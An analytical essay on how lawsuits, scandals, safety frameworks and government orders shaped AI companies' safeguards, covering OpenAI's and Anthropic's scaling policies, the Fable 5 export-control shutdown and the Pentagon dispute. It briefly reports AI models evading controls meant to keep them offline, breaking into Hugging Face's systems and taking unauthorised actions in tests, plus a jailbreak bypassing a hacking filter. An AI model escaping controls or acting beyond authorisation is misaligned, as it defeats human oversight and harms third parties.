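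OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts that dated from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). In the Canadian cases, OpenAI argued in November 2026 that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat (Field, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, 2026).

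The number of suits has kept growing. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped 13 of them so that they could share evidence and legal rulings (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). By June there were at least 18. That month Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Eight more states sued on 14 October, mainly accusing the company of making unfounded safety claims (Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026)). Texas also sued in October (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, an overview from November, mentions no verdict against the company.

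A lawsuit can reveal a company's internal decisions even without a verdict. Several families allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests for GPT-4o into one week in May 2024 to launch a day before Google presented a new Gemini model (IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*). If internal documents confirm this, they will be some of the most direct evidence that competition shortens testing.

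### Speed and cost

| Change | Main source of pressure | Time taken | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's adult mode shelved | Advisers, staff, investors | About 2 months after the advisers objected | A feature it had not launched |
| Grok's image limits | Regulators and public outcry | 9 days after Ofcom's first contact, 8 months after Koltai's discovery | Part of an existing feature |
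| Character.AI's ban for minors | Families, regulators, journalists | About a year after the first suits | Its main product for everyone under 18 |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Families, then state governments | Almost a year after the Raine suit | Some freedom in how it serves teenagers |

The fastest change, Anthropic's reversal over Fable 5, followed a complaint about worse answers for AI researchers, while the slowest changes followed deaths. So the severity of the harm did not determine the speed. What the company had to give up probably mattered more. Anthropic kept its restriction and only had to make it visible to users, while Character.AI had to turn away a whole group of customers. It also takes longer to build an age check than to block a type of picture. With so few cases, all of them famous, nobody can separate these causes properly.

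### Which harms damage a reputation

A scandal costs a developer money only if people notice the harm and connect it with that developer. The expected loss is therefore:

Expected loss = chance that people notice × chance that they trace it to the developer × loss if they do

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would prevent one harm. The developer would lose $10 million in business, legal fees and fines if people traced the harm to it. The probabilities below are invented.

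| Harm | People notice | They trace it | Expected loss | Does the safeguard pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undressed photo posted under the chatbot's name | 90% | 90% | $8.1 million | Yes |
| Suicide after months of private chats | 50% | 50% | $2.5 million | Just |
| Pupils gradually thinking less for themselves | 20% | 10% | $0.2 million | No |

Delay weakens the incentive further. If the developer expected the loss in the second row only after three years, and valued money 20% less for each year it had to wait, the expected loss would fall to about $1.3 million and the safeguard would no longer pay for itself.

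Rare harms are also difficult because a clean record is weak evidence of care. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 90% chance of not happening in ten years.

Harm is easier to notice and trace when its victims can be identified. They have names and relatives, and a chat log shows what the chatbot wrote and when. Lawyers seem to favour such cases when choosing examples. The states suing OpenAI also complain of bad tax advice and damage to critical thinking, but Bernard and Hendrix find that the states' examples concentrate on physical harm and things that can lead to it. Even a chat log does not settle what caused a death, as OpenAI's defence in the Raine case shows.

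Safeguards added after a scandal or lawsuit often cover little beyond the problem that prompted them. Character.AI protected minors but let adults keep using the same characters. X blocked one kind of generated picture only where it was illegal, and the later limits on pornography in Grok's app applied to people in Britain.

Advocates have also sued to prevent a harm that has not happened yet. On 12 November 2026 a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt further development, citing catastrophic risks (BNN Bloomberg's *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026)). In such a case, plaintiffs have no past victim to present to a jury and no single company to blame. Investors still bought Anthropic's shares eagerly a week later.

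### When criticism changed little

Grok's behaviour between May and December 2025 suggests that visible, traceable harm is not enough to bring safeguards back. The pictures were public, the women in them were identifiable and Grok's name was on the posts, yet xAI's next step was to add spicy mode. By January 2026 there were far more images, and regulators who could fine X had begun asking questions. A bad reputation seems to have mattered to xAI mainly once somebody with power over it took up the complaint.

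Some companies may even benefit from notoriety. A chatbot that attracts customers by being less restricted than its rivals can gain users from criticism that would embarrass a company selling to banks and schools. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed or never built Grok's guardrails for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She links to a report in *Le Monde* that French prosecutors suspected, but had not established, that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value.

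### Effects on users, revenue and value

There is little sign that customers left OpenAI in protest. ChatGPT gained about 100 million weekly users between October 2025 and February 2026, while the lawsuits accumulated. In March its revenue was still rising, to an estimated $20 billion a year, according to Lui's *Open AI enterre son projet de conversations érotiques avec l'IA*. These totals can't show whether ChatGPT would have grown faster without the lawsuits.

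Expected losses seem to have influenced OpenAI more. It told investors, in the same week it shelved adult mode, that the lawsuits over users' deaths were among the main risks to its business. Such losses could be large. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million over harm to children, and a judge later added more than $500 million and ordered changes to its products for young users, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness* (2026). Meta is appealing.

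Vergnolle cites an estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025, but a single figure can't show whether the scandal attracted people or drove them away. X blocked some pictures only in certain countries, so it could use its own records to compare how use and subscriptions changed there and elsewhere after 14 January.

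## Why do developers rewrite their promises to hold back?

Scandals and lawsuits lead companies to restrict products that have already hurt someone. In a safety framework, a developer tries to plan restrictions in advance by naming the capabilities that would make a future model dangerous and the protections that would have to be in place by then. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed within a few months. Both companies promised to hold back any model that was too dangerous for their existing protections, and both have since rewritten that promise.

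### Why the promise becomes harder to keep

A promise to pause costs little while no model is near the threshold. Suppose the promise earns a young company $100 million worth of trust from customers, recruits and governments. The company sees a 10% chance that it will ever have to pause, and a pause would cost it $500 million. The expected cost of the promise is therefore $50 million, half of what it earns, so the promise is worth making.

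Three years later the company is ten times larger, so a pause would cost $5 billion, and the chance of reaching the threshold soon has risen to 50%. It has already enjoyed most of the benefit of the promise. These amounts are invented, but they show how its choices have changed:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pause if a model crosses the threshold | 50% × $5 billion = $2.5 billion |
| Wait, and break the promise if a model crosses the threshold | 50% × $1 billion in lost trust = $0.5 billion |
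| Rewrite the promise now | $0.3 billion in lost trust |

Economists call such a promise time-inconsistent, because keeping it is no longer in the company's interest when the time comes. Revising the promise before it comes due harms the company least, so one would expect companies to revise their promises shortly before they have to act on them. But a company might also revise a promise then because it has learned that the promise was badly designed, so the timing alone does not show why it did so.

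### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI originally said it would not release any model posing more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has no medium level. The framework allows OpenAI to release a model with "High" capability once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires protections during development too for a "Critical" model, which could open an entirely new route to such harm.

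The same version introduced a competitor clause. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of capability. The company's announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only releases, so the clause itself is slightly broader. OpenAI must meet four conditions:

| Condition | How well outsiders can check it |
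|---|---|
| It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did | Poorly, since rivals keep many test results private |
| The change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm | Poorly, since OpenAI makes the estimate |
| It publicly acknowledges the change | Easily |
| Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to show this | Depends on what it shares |

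Remaining more protective than a rival may not be enough to keep the overall risk down. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack. They first try a rival's model, whose safeguards stop half of them, and the 50 who fail then try OpenAI's. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of these, two or three more people succeed, or about 53 in total. If OpenAI loosens its safeguards to stop only 60%, the total rises to 70. OpenAI is still more protective than its rival, but a third more attackers succeed. The condition on overall risk should rule out this change, provided OpenAI estimates the risk correctly.

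Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risks that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but not to state how much weight it gave those risks.

A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate standards, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

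### Anthropic's promise before 2026

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability level, the company needed a stricter set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic (2026) recalls that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

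Anthropic's promise to hold back always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its protections if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI added its own competitor clause six months later.

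Anthropic also relaxed some requirements as they began to apply. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the round it completed just before this change was three days late. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued, perhaps correctly, that few employees could do so and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards.

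### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective from 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections not ready in time | Pause development and release | No general duty to pause |
| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
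| Security against theft by most states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Plans for stronger protections | Broad standards, largely undefined | A public roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |
| Public account of the risks | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |
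| Outside review | Expert input | Full public review, required only in narrow circumstances |

The roadmap's goals include ambitious security research and a central record of Anthropic's important development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble. Anthropic grades its own progress and promises to try not to lower a goal simply because it can't meet it.

In a Risk Report, Anthropic must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. The chief executive and another company officer normally approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. In that case, the report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation.

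Outside review is required only if a model is "highly capable" and the public report omits so much that an independent researcher could not judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The reviewers would see almost everything and publish their opinion, and they could not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic can avoid the requirement by publishing more, which gives it a useful reason to be open. Outsiders are already reviewing some reports. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, an independent evaluator, questioned one report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

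### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does |
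| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix does not require a delay in a close race if even one competitor is careless. Even if all of them are careful, it may not require a delay, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor. With four competitors and an independent 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each, Anthropic would have it for all four only 24% of the time. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

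Uncertainty about rivals has opposite effects under OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. OpenAI keeps its stricter requirements unless it can confirm that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay in a close race unless it can confirm that its rivals have been careful. Williams and Freund make a similar point about Anthropic's old policy, which started from strong protections and let the company lower them.

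### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Outsiders can learn something about the company's intentions from this, but they could not show that it had broken such a promise.

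Another April revision strengthened oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers. Until July, all employees with ordinary clearance were entitled to read Risk Reports in full. The rule now guarantees full access only to at least 200 employees, and the others see a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic made this change to protect sensitive information as the company grew, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice if a public report omits something important.

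The revisions also changed the thresholds. Version 3.0's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons was a model that could "significantly help" expert teams. In May, Anthropic replaced this with a model that could substitute for a world-leading specialist whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The new threshold is broader in one respect, because it covers weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 while the old one required far more, but the test of replacing a specialist sounds harder for a model to meet. Anthropic said the revision matched the threat better. Two weeks later it launched Fable 5, having judged with some difficulty that the model fell short of the threshold.

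The July version redefined "highly capable", the term on which the promises to delay depend. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also qualifies if overall AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is probably the cause. Suppose capabilities had been growing ninefold a year, and a chip shortage would have cut this to threefold, but automated researchers kept it at ninefold. AI would be contributing hugely, but the speed test would not be met because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating.

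### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's central argument in version 3.0 is that if it paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". More careful companies would then no longer be able to study safety or benefit the public. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023, led Anthropic's rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity, Karnofsky (2026) presents the change mainly as correcting design flaws. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. People understood the old policy to require security against state-backed hackers by then, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that security without pausing, potentially for years.

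Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade governments to act. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused on such inconclusive evidence might look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

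The old policy also made honest assessment harder. Karnofsky argues that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means stopping work, everyone is under enormous pressure to find that it hasn't. He does not think Anthropic's judgements were unreasonable, but says he felt the pressure.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior researcher. It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed this threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a documented case that it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own aims. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had already done some of this work by voluntarily publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6,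 but it was no longer required to make the case.

The argument against pausing alone depends on how much the pause would raise the risk from other developers. Suppose two careful developers each add 1 percentage point to the annual risk of a catastrophe and a careless one adds 4, for a total of 6. If the careful two pause, the total falls to 4. The pause makes the world more dangerous only if the careless developer's contribution then rises above 6, an increase of more than half. It might rise because the developer gains customers and influence or can no longer use the others' safety research. An increase that large is hard to believe after a pause of a few weeks, but more plausible after one of several years.

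### The case against dropping it

Critics value the old promise to pause because pausing would lose a company money, which would give outsiders reason to believe that it took the danger seriously. Williams and Freund argue that a pause might have prompted governments to act. They expect much less reaction if Anthropic admits in a Risk Report that the danger is unacceptable but releases the model anyway.

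The change may also weaken rivals' reasons to hold back. In some models of the AI race, a company that credibly promises to slow down leads others to slow down too. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will now lower their commitments without adding roadmaps or Risk Reports. But little restraint would be lost if, as Karnofsky argues, no leading company would have paused for long because of such a policy and some close competitors would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

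Williams and Freund came to view version 3.0 more favourably. They would rather a company be open about its limits than make a promise it would not keep, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they argue that if companies can't act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since circulated a draft federal bill. Its head of federal affairs said the aim was to let the government ask a court to block dangerous models with inadequate safeguards. The commentator thezvi objected that the draft would override state laws without setting a very strong federal standard (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

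Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that in changing its policy Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety", and that it had always paid too little attention to the everyday harms of existing chatbots (AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*).

The criticism returned on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement saying that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, the signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They accused the company of winning trust through its reputation for safety while retreating from its commitments and racing towards AI that improves itself. Both supporters and opponents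 of faster AI development signed. The supporters presumably did not want a promise to pause, so the list does not show how many signatories wanted it restored.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly, but it had responded to similar criticism. In September, after a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives", the company replied that its policy sets out when to slow development (City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Since February, the policy has required slowing down only in the situations described in its appendix. In October, Dario Amodei answered a list of complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that included version 3.0. Amodei's examples of costly choices included delaying Mythos, filtering biology questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These are good evidence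 that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but weaker evidence about what it would do if safety required a long pause.

### The pauses of summer 2026

Both companies stopped some training within six months of version 3.0. In July, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems (OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. This was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

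OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the work caused "great cost and delays" to research. New monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. If the monitoring system raised a top-priority alert that staff could not dismiss within 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the activity.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the AI Security Institute. None of the commitments in the company's appendix clearly required this pause, so dropping the promise had not made Anthropic unwilling to stop.

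OpenAI still had a promise to stop, but it is unclear how closely the company followed it. On 7 August OpenAI determined that its new model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Its framework called for a halt in development until the company had specified adequate standards. OpenAI paused many Astra jobs but let others continue under stricter security. Whether this kept the promise depends on whether the new security rules counted as adequate standards, and it was up to OpenAI to decide that. On 18 August the company was still planning the framework update it had expected to make before any model got this far.

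Neither company lost its leading position. Anthropic released a new model on 1 September, and OpenAI launched Astra two days later. This counts against the fear that even a short pause lets careless rivals take over. But it doesn't show what would happen if one company stopped for a year, because these pauses lasted weeks and both leading developers slowed down that summer.

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had meanwhile signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which suggests that at least some rivals would welcome joint restraint. But both companies paused only after their models had escaped control. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just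 ad hoc decisions.

### Has any developer invoked a competitor clause?

No developer is publicly known to have invoked one. OpenAI would have to announce doing so, and its accounts of the summer don't mention it. When it prepared to release Astra, OpenAI said the model's safeguards were sufficient under the existing framework, not that a rival's conduct had justified weaker safeguards.

Anthropic rewrote its policy instead of using its old exception. Karnofsky had considered keeping the promise until the company needed the exception, but feared other developers would conclude that they could scrap such commitments once they became inconvenient. If Anthropic had announced an exception, the public would have known when competition had changed a particular decision. Under version 3.0, weaker requirements apply from the start, so outsiders must look for that information in the Risk Reports.

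### Keeping a model inside the company

Instead of pausing, a developer can withhold a dangerous model from the public and use it only internally. This prevents customers from misusing the model, but does not stop it from breaking out of a test or sabotaging the company's research. OpenAI reported that an internal model was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

A company also gives up less by keeping a model internal than by pausing. It loses sales but can still use the model to build the next one, and rivals may not know how far ahead it is. Anthropic's policy gives outsiders some warning by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. Anthropic makes that determination itself, so a company reluctant to reach that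 conclusion could delay the warning.

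## What happens when a government demands tighter or looser safeguards?

Under its own policy, Anthropic judges when a model is too dangerous to release. On 12 June 2026 the US government overrode that judgement and forced the company to withdraw Claude Fable 5, three days after launch, because researchers had found a way past part of the model's hacking filter. The government was already punishing Anthropic for having too many safeguards. In March the Pentagon had excluded the company from its supply chain because Anthropic would not drop two limits on military use. The government acted as a regulator in June and as a customer in March, and these roles give a developer different reasons to change a safeguard.

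### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

The researchers worked for Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with senior officials on 11 June. Dario Amodei then argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. A person familiar with Anthropic said officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

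Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The restriction took effect at once and covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to switch both models off for everyone to comply. A developer that had already checked its customers' passports might have been able to keep serving Americans. Such orders give companies a reason to collect more identity documents.

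### What the bypass could do

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was and how Anthropic had responded. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the company had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness". According to the article, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of the underlying model. IAPP reports that another official called the export controls "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

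Anthropic denied refusing to fix anything. On the day of the order, it wrote that the bypass had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7.

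Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that summary is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the earlier safeguards, which the department had found inadequate when it issued the order.

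Anthropic had an interest in these results, but it named the models it had tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The government published nothing as specific. Nolan reports that, according to Semafor's sources, officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

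### What Anthropic did to get Fable 5 back

Anthropic's new classifier blocked Amazon's technique almost every time, but the company acknowledged, without giving a figure, that it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The launch filters had had little effect on programmers, who now faced more false alarms because of a fix for a bypass that Anthropic itself considered minor.

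Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use it, citing Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. Officials could name the users of Mythos 5 in an annex to a letter, which they could not do for a public chatbot. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

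Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company had its planned share listing at stake as well as its federal business, because investors would not like a company whose products the government could switch off at will.

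### Was the order proportionate?

Most of the outside experts who commented thought it was not. Dozens of cybersecurity specialists signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable", CyberScoop reports. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that all software has flaws that need patching and that this is not a national security crisis. Senator Mark Warner questioned the motive, since the administration had often weakened other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic.

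William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce who ran export controls, was more sympathetic to the officials' difficulty. He writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that controlling too little gives adversaries dangerous technology, while controlling too much costs American firms revenue and encourages other countries to build substitutes. Some European politicians reacted to the shutdown much as he would expect, by calling for AI that no foreign government could withdraw. Reinsch also doubts that any technical fix is permanent.

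A regulator, like a classifier, has to act before it is clear whether the danger is real. Suppose a shutdown would cost users and the company $1 billion, and leaving a serious bypass open would do $20 billion of damage. Officials should then order the shutdown if they think there is more than a 5% chance that the bypass is serious. They could quickly improve that estimate by testing whether rival models could find the same flaws. Anthropic said it had run this test before the day was over, and officials who distrusted the company could have repeated it. Based on public information, a demand to block the technique within days would have been enough, though secret evidence that attackers were using it could justify a stronger response.

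The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers it plausible but notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it less plausible, because someone who sends Fable 5 a question never receives the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department had often sent similar private letters to chip exporters, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. These doubts didn't help Anthropic at the time, because it had to comply within hours and the government lifted the order long before a court was likely to rule on it.

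### What a sudden order teaches a developer

Over-blocking seems to lose a developer less business than a suspension like this one. By the rough measure used earlier for Fable 5's launch, a filter that ruined 5% of sessions would take about a year to lose as much business as a suspension of nearly three weeks.

A developer may even save money by blocking requests it believes are safe. Suppose an answer to a debugging question is worth 10 cents to the developer and adds no danger, because other public models give the same answer. If one such answer in a billion led to a shutdown costing $300 million, the expected cost of each answer would be 30 cents. The developer would save money by blocking them all, although this would protect nobody. A penalty improves safety only if it follows dangerous answers more often than answers that merely look bad in a report.

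Developers also learn to stay close to officials. Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington within days of the order, and the company later promised staff and computing power that a small developer could hardly match. But closeness did not protect Anthropic in June, even though both the US and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, as CEPA points out. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order might make developers less open with the government, since anything they disclose could become grounds for a shutdown.

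The order made Anthropic more open in one respect. The company launched a programme that lets anyone report a hacking jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* attributes this partly to the suspension, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handled such reports well. The programme pays nothing and excludes biological weapons, where outside testers might help most.

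### The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers. In September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The Pentagon would not accept those two bans.

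On 27 February 2026 President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth made the formal finding four days later. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Anthropic also stood to lose a $200 million contract, which would have equalled only about 4% of its 2025 revenue even if the full amount had been due in a single year.

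The Pentagon's best argument is that an army that builds an AI model into a weapon or a planning system needs to know that it will work in an emergency, when people could die if the model refuses. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a critical system. On this view, elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on surveillance and weapons.

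Anthropic's position is easier to defend if the law has gaps. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does, and the government initially decides what is lawful. The people protected by the surveillance limit are not parties to the contract, so they depend on the developer to insist on that limit, much as the public depends on a filter for questions about weapons.

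### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) ruled for Anthropic on the first. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. The judge, Rita Lin, doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after punishing it and were still discussing the use of Mythos. The first law also requires a risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that a supplier openly enforcing its contract does not fit that description.

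On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority decided that manipulation doesn't require bad intent, and that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Claude had already refused some government users' requests, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems.

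The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not dispute that the first law requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. But the courts differed on why the Pentagon acted. Lin saw punishment for criticism, while the majority in Washington saw a customer excluding a supplier that had refused an essential contract term.

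Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced the decision first and found the reasons afterwards. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse. The case was still open that month, and contractors who used Claude in Pentagon work remained at legal risk.

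### When a customer can penalise a safeguard

Any customer can refuse to buy a product with a restriction it dislikes. The Pentagon could also bar its contractors from using that product on Pentagon work.

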